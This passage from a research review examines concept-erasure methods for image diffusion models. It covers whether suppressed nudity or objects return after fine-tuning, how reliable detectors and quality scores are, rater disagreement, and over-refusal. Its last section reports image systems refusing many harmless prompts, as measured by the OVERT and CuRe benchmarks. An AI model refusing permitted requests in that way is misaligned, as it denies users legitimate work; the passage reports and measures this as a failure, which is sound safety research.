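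Suppose one number measures the look shared by all cartoon characters and a second measures what is unique to Snoopy. Let Snoopy be (1, 1) and the kept characters (2, 0). Removing the component along Snoopy's vector would turn a kept character into (1, −1), severely damaging it. With $s=0.5$, CARE's direction is about (0.22, 2), and the kept character becomes (1.98, −0.22). Snoopy becomes (0.88, −0.10), so it still looks like a cartoon character but no longer like Snoopy.

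In the experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, removing Snoopy this way lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy prompts from 28.5 to 19.4. FID was 4.4 for Mickey Mouse and 7.4 for SpongeBob, compared with more than 110 for both after MACE. According to the appendix, however, the CLIP score for SpongeBob, a concept meant to be preserved, fell from 27.3 to 22.7, which is hard to reconcile with such a low FID.

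Tests of individual settings are also consistent with a trade-off. With $s$ at 0.1 or below, CARE barely removed Bruce Lee. Adding closely related people to the kept concepts also weakened removal, because the protected directions then included much of what identified the target. The researchers acknowledge that when a target is entangled with kept concepts, users must still choose between removing the target and preserving those concepts.

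Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They removed a single flower species or dog breed and checked the effect on the others. Their method subtracts most of the target's component from the keys and values in cross-attention, then restores the part that also fits neighbouring concepts. It finds these neighbours automatically among Wikipedia titles. It then sets the network's signals to zero wherever in the image the target still attracts attention.

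After the alpine sea holly was removed, a classifier never recognised it in the generated pictures, and accuracy on the other flowers was 82 per cent of the original. This result met both thresholds, which no method did on average in the 13-method experiment. However, SLD did almost as well on this flower (0 and 81.6 per cent), and the average for the other flowers includes some that look nothing like a sea holly. The other three targets each missed a threshold. For the Chesapeake Bay retriever, 16 per cent of pictures still showed the breed and accuracy on other dogs was 79 per cent.

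Removing ten breeds at once made the trade-off sharper. Shi and colleagues' method kept 92 per cent of the other breeds but left the erased ones recognisable in 27 per cent of pictures. UCE left the erased breeds recognisable in only 4 per cent of pictures but kept just 10 per cent of the others. Shi and colleagues' method clearly strikes a better balance, but it still does not fully remove the erased breeds or fully preserve the rest.

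*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) addresses prompts that bring back an erased concept. Its method, PARSE, searches for such triggers and removes them one by one while limiting how much usefulness the model loses. The paper reports better robustness for unsafe content, styles and objects, with usefulness preserved. It acknowledges that this result depends on the quality of the trigger search. PARSE has not yet been scaled to larger models.

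*Semantic Surgery* (2025) makes the boldest claim for nudity, reporting over 98 per cent fewer nudity detections on I2P than SAFREE and an FID of 12.2, better than the unedited model's 14.04. That FID was measured on general COCO captions, so it can't show damage to concepts closely related to nudity. Shi and colleagues also used COCO captions to measure how well images matched their prompts after the nudity edit. They add that some nudity may remain at balanced settings and that stronger settings reduce quality.

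### The neighbours of nudity and violence

Wang and colleagues tested only objects and left harmful concepts to future work. Extending the argument to nudity requires deciding which concepts are its neighbours. These fall into two groups that need different treatment.

Classical sculpture, life drawings and many medical images contain nudity, so an edit that robustly removes nudity has to remove them too, however good the algorithm. An operator who wants to keep the Venus de Milo needs a narrower target, such as sexual content, and a detector that can distinguish it from other nudity. Automatic judges may fail to make this distinction. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* includes an example in which the judge describes a white statue of a nude woman and marks it as violating the nudity policy.

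Images of swimwear, underwear and bare-chested wrestlers resemble nudity without containing it, so the proof does not imply that removing nudity must damage them. How closely they resemble it depends on how the tester defines nudity. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia, which leaves a bikini well outside the target, but a test that also counts bare bellies would include it.

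Context distinguishes many of these cases better than visible content does, but current methods don't always use it. *UnHype* (2026), which edits the model's weights, acknowledges that its suppression of nudity partly follows keywords at the expense of the wider meaning, and that this is common among such methods. Such an edit could plausibly spoil an image of nude lipstick.

The closest existing evidence is a test by Komaei Koma and colleagues, in which every method that suppressed nearly all the nudity also did worse on harmless rewrites of the same prompts. This included ACE, the apparent exception on general composition. Overlap would predict this result, although the rewrites covered people in general and didn't single out swimwear or art. Developers also can't easily settle for weaker suppression of nudity, because many of the prompts that produce it never mention it, like the indirect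 prompts in the horse experiment.

Violence has even less clear boundaries. *GrOCE* (2025) illustrates its removal of violence with the prompt "Two men are fighting", which could describe an assault, a boxing match or a scene from a children's film. Photographs of surgery and images of gore both show blood and open flesh, and differ mainly in purpose. Defining an activation region requires a detector that can determine whether a picture shows the concept. The CLIP classifier recognised 97 per cent of the pictures of the five original targets, but for violence people would first have to agree on which pictures count as violent. A first estimate of the overlap for nudity should be easy to make, because it needs only the unedited model's activations for prompts about nudity, swimwear, sculpture and medicine.

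## Tests of whether a suppressed concept is still in the model

Nearly all the tests so far check the pictures an edited model produces straight after the edit. If the prompt asks for a dog and no dog appears, the edit passes. But a model could pass because it has lost the ability to draw dogs, or because it can still draw them but no longer does so when prompted with the word "dog". The difference matters because people keep training models after an edit, and training that has nothing to do with dogs may bring the dogs back.

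### Avoidance and removal

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two outcomes of concept erasure, removal and avoidance. (They are a different team from the developers of MACE.) Removal makes the model unlikely to produce pictures of the target, whatever the prompt. Avoidance changes where the prompt steers generation but leaves the model able to draw the target. A coherent substitute picture doesn't prove removal, because even the unedited model produces one from a random string of letters.

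They edited Stable Diffusion with seven methods, using ten objects and three artists' styles as targets. Two of the methods are new here. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at denoising pictures of the target. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the target more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. They checked each edit with ordinary prompts, then ran several tests of whether the model could still draw the target. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised what the picture was meant to show.

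| Edit | Target, ordinary prompts | Target, strongest test | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

UCE and gradient ascent differ by less than four percentage points with ordinary prompts, but by 71 points in the strongest test. Models edited with the three methods that hold up in that test draw unrelated concepts correctly only 52 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 70 to 75 per cent for the other four methods.

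Some of this loss looks avoidable. Task Vector resists the strongest test as well as STEREO does and scores eight points higher on unrelated concepts. ESD-u, which retrains the layers outside cross-attention, has half the recovery rate of ESD-x and loses only one point on unrelated concepts.

Lu and colleagues also looked at what the model drew in place of the target as they made each edit stronger. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to settle on one consistent substitute, while both versions of ESD produced varied pictures. This fits the distinction between removing a concept and avoiding it. If the prompt still steers towards a dog that the model can't draw, the model should draw the nearest thing it can, but if the steering itself is broken, it could draw almost anything. The researchers accept that this sign is unreliable, since avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute.

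STEREO and Task Vector don't fit clearly into either category, because they looked thorough in some tests and much less thorough in others. Some tests also give the edited model part of the target, so a positive result may overstate how much the model had kept. None of the 13 targets was nudity or violence.

### What ordinary fine-tuning brings back

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, ran a test closer to everyday use, in which nobody tries to recover the suppressed concept. They edited a model to suppress a concept, fine-tuned it on harmless pictures, and checked whether the concept had returned. Fine-tuning is further training on a small dataset, and is the usual way to adapt a model to a new purpose.

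They used seven methods that edit the model's weights: ESD, UCE, MACE, SalUn, EraseDiff, Scissorhands and SDD, which is related to ESD. The separate tasks included removing 100 celebrities, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), the character Iron Man, and four kinds of unsafe content together (hate, harassment, violence and self-harm). They then fine-tuned the edited models on pictures from the same broad domain as the target, but without the target itself. After the celebrity edit, for example, they used 25 pictures of each of ten other celebrities. After the unsafe-content edit, they used I2P prompts whose images the detector Q16 had never flagged.

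The table shows how often a detector found the target concept in Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures before and after fine-tuning. SDD has no result for unsafe content because the model could not draw anything after that edit.

| Edit | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 35.5% | – |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
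| Scissorhands | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

For celebrities, ESD ends up close to the unedited model, for which the MACE paper reports 96 per cent with the same detector. MACE loses part of its effect on celebrities but none on objects. UCE's results barely change in any column. Iron Man came back less often, in 37 per cent of pictures after EraseDiff, 27 per cent after MACE and none after UCE.

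UCE's stability on unsafe content is less impressive because the edit had removed very little, so there was little to bring back. The researchers picked I2P prompts for which Q16 had flagged at least 70 per cent of Stable Diffusion's images, and the rate after the edit was still 64.9 per cent. MACE is the only edit in this column that removed a large share of the unsafe content and kept it out. But two comparisons described earlier found that MACE's image quality collapsed when it suppressed several kinds of harm at once, so image quality may have suffered here too. Suriyakumar and colleagues say they chose settings in which the models stayed useful, which makes this somewhat less likely.

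On Stable Diffusion 2.1, ESD at first suppressed unsafe content much better than UCE, but then lost nearly all of its gain. Its figure rose from 15.5 to 78.0 per cent, while UCE's rose from 65.2 to 71.5 per cent.

After fine-tuning, some models also began to draw erased objects in response to prompts for other objects, such as a car when the prompt was for an airplane. This happened with ESD, SDD, MACE and UCE in at least one of the object tasks.

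### Why UCE is stable and still recoverable

UCE is the most stable edit in this experiment, but the concepts it suppresses are the most recoverable in the tests by Lu and colleagues. The two results appear to contradict each other.

Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE is stable because its formula maps a name directly to a more general concept, such as "a person", and changes only cross-attention. MACE's formula works on the words around the name, and its second stage uses training, which later training may undo more easily. They also fine-tuned only UCE's cross-attention layers, which contain the edit, and the model still did not generate the celebrities.

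If that is right, the two results are consistent. UCE blocks the link between a name and a face but leaves the model able to draw the face. Fine-tuning on portraits of ten other people doesn't train the model to restore that link for the erased name, so the block survives, but a test that doesn't depend on the name can still find the face. Stability under fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a concept has been removed. This explanation also suggests why UCE does badly on violence and self-harm, which have no single name to block.

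### A linear model of the return

To explain why harmless training can revive a concept, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a much simpler denoiser, a single matrix $W$. It takes a mix of picture and noise, $x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, and predicts the noise as $Wx_t$. The forgotten concept occupies a set of directions $C$, and after a perfect edit $W$ has no output along them. The gradients from the new training pictures, which determine how training changes the weights, span another set of directions, $S$.

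With $P_C$ and $P_S$ for the projections onto these sets, the overlap $\gamma$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $P_SP_CP_S$. The part of the gradient that falls on the forgotten directions then satisfies

$$\lVert P_C\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t\rVert\ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

In the simplest case, there is one forgotten direction and one training direction. If the overlap $\gamma$ is measured along the training direction, $\sqrt{\gamma}$ is the cosine of the angle between them. At $\alpha_t=0.75$, the bound is 0.5 for an angle of 60 degrees, about 0.17 for 80 degrees, and 0 for a right angle. The guaranteed push back towards the concept is proportional to the square root of the overlap. Under a second bound, the same push changes the weights more when the new pictures vary little along the forgotten directions, because the loss is flatter there.

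The paper concludes that some return is inevitable whenever the two sets overlap at all, but the bound doesn't fully support this. Because $\gamma$ is a smallest eigenvalue, a single training direction at right angles to the forgotten ones makes it zero, and a varied training set will nearly always contain such a direction.

A change in the weights also doesn't necessarily mean that a concept has returned. Training on pictures that never vary along a forgotten direction still changes $W$ there, because the model learns to treat everything in that direction as noise, which would suppress the concept further. The linear model has no prompt, so it can't distinguish UCE from ESD, whose results differ most. It plausibly explains why related training is risky, but the evidence that concepts return comes from the experiments.

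### Other fine-tuning tests

*Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) independently reports the same effect and adds that it also affects companies that keep their weights private but let customers pay to fine-tune the model. The effect can occur even if neither the company nor the customer does anything wrong.

Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, compared 11 edits on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a few repeated on newer models. They fine-tuned each edited model on about 5,000 everyday COCO pictures and scored its robustness as

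$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the unsafe rate, in percentage points. A score of 0.5 means no change. RECE scored 0.98 and UCE 0.94, which agrees with the earlier finding that UCE is stable. AdvUnlearn scored 0.16 and an older edit, Forget-Me-Not, 0.15.

The formula turns small changes into large differences in score, so the low scores sound worse than they are. Converted back, 0.16 corresponds to a rise of only about 1.7 percentage points, and RECE's 0.98 to a fall of about 4. ESD's 0.68 means it became slightly safer. Results were worse when the captions were in Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi, where ESD averaged 0.29, a rise of just under one point. The ranking is informative, but these numbers don't support the paper's claim of a safety collapse.

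After fine-tuning, FID improved for all 11 edits, and the CLIP score rose or stayed the same. An operator who checked only those scores would conclude that the update had gone well.

UCE also scored well on FLUX, at 0.91. Two other teams found that UCE barely suppresses nudity on FLUX, so this may be another case where there was little suppression to lose. Alam and colleagues don't report a score for unedited FLUX for comparison.

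### ResAlign

If fine-tuning undoes an edit, developers can include fine-tuning in the edit's own training. ResAlign, which appeared in the composition tests above, does this. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, train the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)+a\,R(\theta)+b\left[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}})-L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\right]$$

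The first term is low when the model is bad at denoising unsafe pictures. The second, unrelated to the robustness score above, keeps predictions for harmless prompts close to the original model's. In the third term, which is new, $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ is the weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning, so the bracket measures how much harmful ability that round would restore.

Calculating how a change in $\theta$ affects $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ by tracing every fine-tuning step would take far too much memory. Li and colleagues instead treat fine-tuning as a search for weights that fit the new data while staying near the starting weights, and minimise $L_{\text{FT}}(\theta')+\tfrac12\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2$ over $\theta'$. The effect of changing $\theta$ can then be calculated from the final weights alone. If the fine-tuning loss has a curvature of 0.5 in some weight, moving that weight's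 starting value by 1 moves its final value by 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. For the full network, they approximate the same relation with five rounds of a simple iterative calculation.

The program randomly varies the pictures, learning rate, number of steps and training method in the simulated fine-tuning. Most of the third term's benefit comes from this variety. After real fine-tuning on harmless pictures, an edit without the term had an unsafe rate of 22.7 per cent. Adding the term with one fixed simulation lowered the rate only to 18.3 per cent. Varying the pictures lowered it to 3.2 per cent, and varying the other settings as well lowered it to 1.9 per cent.

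The main comparison uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 and I2P's sexual prompts. The two fine-tuning collections are DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB. The FID and CLIP scores are for the edited models before fine-tuning.

| Model | Unsafe rate after the edit | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.0% | – | – | 16.90 | 31.17 |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% | 16.88 | 30.26 |
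| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% | 17.11 | 31.11 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% | 18.31 | 29.01 |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 18.18 | 31.03 |

SafeGen, an edit that trains the self-attention layers to blur sexual images, returns almost to the unedited model's rate. AdvUnlearn also does after training on DiffusionDB, but not after training on DreamBench++. AdvUnlearn's rise of 28 points is far larger than any in *SPQR*, and the differences in prompts, detectors and training data don't obviously explain the gap. DiffusionDB may be a slightly harsher test than "harmless" suggests, because it consists of real users' prompts and pictures, and only DreamBench++ comes with its publishers' assurance that it contains nothing harmful.

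ResAlign's rate rose to 6.9 per cent, many times its starting rate, but it still did far better than the others. On SDXL, its rate rose only from 3.3 to at most 5.9 per cent. The published tests don't include a diffusion transformer. The edited model could still learn new subjects. After training on pictures of a particular dog, it reproduced the dog almost as well as the unedited model did.

The edit takes about one GPU-hour and raises FID from 16.90 to 18.18. The resilience itself doesn't seem to worsen FID, because the version without the third term scored 18.24. Users would more readily notice the distorted, mosaic-like pictures that ResAlign can produce for harmful prompts and prompts related to them. FID on COCO captions can't detect this distortion, which may be connected with the 11 per cent that ResAlign lost on harmless rewrites of nudity prompts in the composition study.

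For developers who want a normal, safe picture instead, Li and colleagues suggest replacing the first term with ESD's objective. With that change, the unsafe rate was 6.1 per cent after the edit and up to 11.8 per cent after fine-tuning. There is still a trade-off between low unsafe rates and a usable picture for a borderline prompt.

The researchers also mixed unsafe pictures into the fine-tuning data. ResAlign stayed safer than the other edits, but its rate of unsafe outputs rose with the share of unsafe pictures in the data. The researchers doubt that any edit can fully withstand such data, because a model that learns new subjects easily can also relearn a suppressed one.

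### The sparse-autoencoder audit

The most recent evidence, from *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026), covers more kinds of target. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to audit six methods on 13 concepts, including objects, artistic styles, copyrighted characters and nudity. After confirming that an edit suppressed its target, they tested whether the edited model could still produce it. Recovery was common for objects and nudity but rare for most styles and characters.

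The audit gives the edited model information about the target from the original model. A positive result therefore shows that the edited model still responds to the concept, but not whether the concept was stored there all along. Shi and colleagues also caution that a negative result applies only to the test they ran. Some of the pictures the detector counted as recoveries contained only textures or parts of the target. The finding on nudity is still a bad sign, since most of these edits are meant to suppress nudity.

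### What a low quality cost can mean

UCE did the least collateral damage in all four independent comparisons. It also leaves most of its targets recoverable, and it removed little violence and self-harm to begin with. It probably does less damage at least partly because it changes so little. The same may be true of RECE, which builds on UCE and had a recovery rate of 58 per cent.

Damaging a model's other abilities doesn't guarantee that the concept is removed either. AdvUnlearn did heavy damage in the composition tests, yet its unsafe rate came close to the unedited model's after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. Its users could lose most of the added safety the first time they update the model.

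Quality scores are therefore hard to compare between edits that remove different amounts of a concept. A fairer method would fine-tune every edited model on the same harmless pictures, measure the unsafe rate afterwards, and compare that rate with the loss of quality. Using the worse of the two fine-tuning results, ESD has an unsafe rate of 22.1 per cent and ResAlign 6.9 per cent. ResAlign has a better CLIP score, but its FID is 1.3 points worse, so its extra safety comes with a modest loss of quality on ordinary captions.

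Making a model avoid a concept without removing it may be enough for a company that runs a fixed model on its own servers, where users can't change the weights. It is much less adequate for weights that anyone can download and train.

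## Human judgement and the reliability of automatic scores

Nearly every unsafe rate in this field comes from a program that inspects the images, usually NudeNet or Q16, and nearly every quality figure comes from FID or the CLIP score. Researchers have compared some of these tools with human labels and found errors that are sometimes large enough to change a ranking.

### What NudeNet and Q16 detect

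NudeNet is a neural network that finds exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. Researchers differ on which parts they count as nudity and how confident the detector must be. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts nine classes, including bare feet, armpits and bellies, at a threshold of 0.6. Kim and Ghadiyaram use a threshold of 0.45. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 because lower thresholds produce too many false alarms.

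The choice of which body parts to count can reverse a result. *ScaleErasure* (2026) reports a separate count for each part on the I2P prompts. Its base model is an autoregressive generator, which builds an image from coarse to fine instead of removing noise.

| Model | All nine classes | Armpits, bellies and feet | Women's breasts, buttocks, anus and genitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1,042 | 711 | 303 |
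| UCE | 646 | 288 | 345 |
| RECE | 549 | 255 | 278 |
| ESD-u | 296 | 205 | 82 |
| ScaleErasure | 182 | 135 | 46 |

The few remaining detections are of men's chests. UCE reduces the total number of nudity detections by 38 per cent, but most of the detections it removes are of armpits, and detections of the most explicit body parts increase.

Q16 covers a much wider range of content. It uses CLIP to turn a picture into a vector and checks whether that vector is closer to a learned "morally positive" or "morally negative" text vector. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) matched Q16's training data to a list of harms and concluded that it covers hate, violence and self-harm, among others, but not sexual content. Many researchers therefore run both tools.

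### Error rates on generated images

Qu and colleagues tested eight detectors on about 10,000 images, half real and half AI-generated. Three of the researchers had labelled the images by hand. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe images caught with the share of flagged images that are actually unsafe; a perfect score is 1. On AI-generated images, NudeNet scored 0.60 for sexual content, while Q16 scored 0.84 for shocking images, 0.61 for violence and 0.34 for hate. Across real and generated images in the hate category, Q16 missed 31 per cent of the hateful images and flagged 17 per cent of the harmless ones.

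Artistic style is one cause of the errors. When the researchers redrew unsafe photographs as oil paintings, NudeNet and Q16 generally missed more of them as the style became stronger. The generated images came from Lexica, the gallery that also supplied the I2P prompts, so the unsafe rates measured on I2P may be too low for its many prompts that ask for paintings.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, tested both tools on images that Stable Diffusion generated from prompts with and without nudity. The last column below is calculated from their published figures.

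| Detector | Nude pictures caught | Alarms that were correct | Other pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 56.9% | 99.6% | 0.24% |
| Q16 | 5.8% | 88.4% | 0.76% |

NudeNet almost never raised a false alarm here, but it missed more than 40 per cent of nude pictures. Even on a hand-picked set of obvious nudes, it found an exposed body part in only 73 per cent of them.

In Chen and colleagues' comparison of 13 methods, NudeNet agreed with the expert labels for nudity on 81.8 per cent of the unedited model's 8,015 pictures. Only 16 per cent of the pictures contained nudity, so a program that always answered "no" would have agreed on 84 per cent.

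False alarms are much more common on pictures that come close to nudity, which edited models often produce under attack. When *VisualErase* ran two attacks on its own edited model, NudeNet at a threshold of 0.45 flagged 19.5 and 30.5 per cent of the resulting pictures. A stricter check found no recognisable anatomy in either set. Blurred patches, male torsos, armour and puppets had set off NudeNet. However, the stricter check missed four of 19 true cases in a labelled set, so the real rate could be slightly above zero.

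Nudity detectors may raise more false alarms on newer models. *TEA* (2026) ran two detectors on the same FLUX.1 Dev images, generated from the MMA-Diffusion attack prompts. NudeNet flagged 67.9 per cent, while LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge safety, flagged 11.5 per cent. The examples that NudeNet still flagged after the TEA edit showed clothed people, with detections on shoulders, midriffs and upper chests. The paper suggests that FLUX's sharper, more realistic skin triggers NudeNet more easily. Some of the nudity that other teams found on FLUX after an edit may therefore be false alarms, and the gap between FLUX and Stable Diffusion 1.4 may be smaller than it looks.

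### Why very low unsafe rates are hard to trust

Suppose that a detector catches a share $r$ of unsafe pictures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe ones. If the true unsafe rate is $s$, the measured rate is

$$q=rs+f(1-s)$$

If a model produces 17 unsafe pictures for I2P's 4,703 prompts, its true rate is 0.36 per cent. With $r=0.57$ and $f=0.03$, the detector catches about 10 of the 17 and also flags about 141 safe pictures. The measured rate is then 3.2 per cent, about nine times the true rate, and about 14 of every 15 flagged pictures are harmless. A model that produced no unsafe pictures would score 3.0 per cent, so the test could hardly distinguish the two models.

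NudeNet flagged 17 of the pictures Concept Steerers produced on I2P, or 0.36 per cent, so its false-alarm rate on them can't have been higher than that. At the 0.24 per cent rate from Liu and colleagues' test, about 11 of the 17 would be false alarms and six would be real. Allowing for unsafe pictures that NudeNet missed, the true total would then be about ten. If none of the 17 were false alarms, it would be about 30. The gap between these two estimates is far larger than the method's lead over TraSCE, which is about four images.

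### What FID and CLIP score miss

FID compares only the means and covariances of image features, so it can miss other differences in their distributions. Suppose a feature equals −1 in half the images of one set and 1 in the other half. In a second set, it equals 0 in three-quarters of the images, −2 in one-eighth and 2 in one-eighth. The feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both sets, so FID computed on this feature alone is 0, even though the two sets have no values in common.

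CMMD (CLIP maximum mean discrepancy) is an alternative without this weakness. It compares CLIP's vectors for individual pictures, using a similarity $k$ that is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. With $x,x'$ drawn from one set and $y,y'$ from the other, it is based on

$$\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

In the example, with $k(x,y)=e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$, this comes to about 0.15 instead of 0. But CMMD, like FID, does not take the prompts into account, so a model like AdvUnlearn, whose pictures look fine but leave out objects, could also score well on it.

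The CLIP score does use the prompt, but it is a poor test of whether a target concept is still in the picture. Liu and colleagues generated pictures from prompts with and without the target words, then scored each picture against both versions of the text. For nudity and for Van Gogh's style, the scores overlapped heavily. When they used CLIP to classify pictures as "nude" or "properly dressed", it labelled 99 per cent of the generated nudes correctly but also labelled about 44 per cent of the other pictures as nude. For churches and parachutes, with "bird" as the alternative, it was correct about 99 per cent of the time. CLIP-based tests are therefore more reliable for objects than for nudity.

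VQAScore, which relies on a vision-language model, seems to match human judgement more closely than CLIP does. Chen and colleagues used it to detect horror, a concept with no fixed list of visible parts, and compared the results with their experts' labels. VQAScore detected 95 per cent of the pictures that the experts had labelled as horror, while CLIP detected 48 per cent.

On harmless pictures, ImageReward, a model trained on people's preferences, gives a very different ranking from FID. By FID, ESD-u is far ahead of both the medium and max presets of Safe Latent Diffusion. By ImageReward, where higher is better, ESD-u (−0.30) is behind the medium preset (0.02) and about level with max (−0.31). ImageReward is still an automatic score, and it mainly measures how well a picture fits its prompt.

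### People comparing edited and unedited pictures

There is little direct human evidence on suppression. Kim and Ghadiyaram showed 22 volunteers pairs of pictures based on 50 safe images, one from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and one from the same model steered away from nudity. The volunteers judged which picture had better visual quality. They preferred the steered picture 44.7 per cent of the time, the unsteered one 44.9 per cent, and neither 10.4 per cent.

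If every volunteer judged all 50 pairs, there were 1,100 judgements, and the margin of error on the difference is at least five or six percentage points. The result rules out an obvious loss of quality but not a small one. The volunteers also judged only how good the pictures looked, not whether the steered ones still matched their prompts. Their judgements of safe images in general are weak evidence about swimwear or classical sculpture, where steering away from nudity is most likely to do damage.

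*SHIFT* (2026), which steers newer transformer-based models, had two annotators examine 120 pictures per concept and record whether an object was present. The annotators didn't know which pictures came from the steered model. This is a sound way to check an object detector, but it doesn't measure image quality, and the paper presents it as a targeted check rather than a broad evaluation.

Larger human studies would be most useful for comparing methods with similar results. It is obvious without a panel of raters that EraseDiff ruined its model, but a developer can't infer much from FID scores of 17 and 18 about whether users would notice a difference.

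### Disagreement about what is harmful

Better detectors would still need human labels as a reference, and people often disagree about which pictures are harmful. The three researchers who labelled the UnsafeBench images used the same written definitions, but their agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) studied this disagreement in *Whose View of Safety?* with a dataset called DIVE. They recruited 637 raters from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. The raters judged 1,000 prompt-image pairs, of which 450 were chosen for bias, 300 for explicit content and 250 for violence. Between 20 and 30 groups rated each pair on a five-point scale for harm to themselves and for harm to others.

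Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It would probably be higher for pictures in general, because the researchers deliberately favoured pairs that trained safety raters had already disagreed about.

The groups differed only slightly on average. The probability that a woman rated harm to herself higher than a man rated harm to himself was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For Black raters compared with white raters, the probability was 0.57. Most of the disagreement must therefore be between individuals within the same group.

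Differences between rater groups mattered more for particular pictures. In a simulation with panels of five, those made up of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 bias pairs that panels of everyone else passed as safe. A developer who relies on a small, uniform panel could miss these cases.

The trained raters flagged 24 per cent of the pairs as unsafe, LlavaGuard 34 per cent and ShieldGemma, another safety classifier, 25 per cent, but only 9 per cent were flagged by all three. All three also missed a large share of the pictures that the diverse raters found biased. Rastogi and colleagues also used a small language model to imitate raters from each group. Its ratings correlated with the real ones at only about 0.23, so it would be a poor substitute for human raters.

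This disagreement gives operators a reason to prefer adjustable steering strength, because a permanent weight edit imposes one group's definition of the target on every user. It also means that an unsafe rate is most informative to researchers for explicit content and least informative for bias.

### Needless refusal

A safety system can also fail by blocking harmless requests. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky and 1,785 harmful ones. For the harmless set, a language model wrote prompts in nine categories, and a second step removed any judged harmful. People checked a sample of the remaining prompts and agreed that more than 92 per cent in every category were harmless. The team then kept the prompts that another model often refused.

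They tested complete systems, including their filters, on a subset of the prompts. A "safe response" to a harmful prompt is either a refusal or a harmless picture.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused, sexual content | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, website | 51.7% | 36.5% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.0% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 68.0% | 57.5% |
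| DALL-E 3, developer interface | 18.5% | 34.0% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 7.5% | 19.5% |

Systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.90). But the developer interface to DALL-E 3 was safer than FLUX1.1 Pro and refused about half as many harmless prompts, so better filters can reduce this tradeoff. The prompts were chosen to provoke refusals, so ordinary users would see far fewer. The systems tested date from 2025 or earlier.

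Rewriting the prompt before generation helped only partly. For sexual content, it lowered Imagen 3's refusals from 68 to 50.5 per cent, but only 66 per cent of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning.

Models can refuse many requests about particular groups of people. In *CuRe* (2025), a test of how well models depict different cultures, DALL-E 3 returned a picture for 33.5 per cent of the prompts about people and 97.6 per cent of those about food. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), which studies stereotypes, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 44 per cent of its prompts about race, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned none for only 0.3 per cent of all prompts. Some of these prompts invite a stereotype, so a refusal may be reasonable, but Nano Banana 2 also refused a neutral prompt about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people on every attempt.

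Cheng and colleagues did not test weight edits or steering. These methods rarely refuse outright, but they can fail less visibly by returning a picture without the thing requested. When Liu and colleagues ran edited models on prompts about nude people, a detector found no person in up to 39 per cent of Receler's pictures, although the edit was meant to remove only the nudity.

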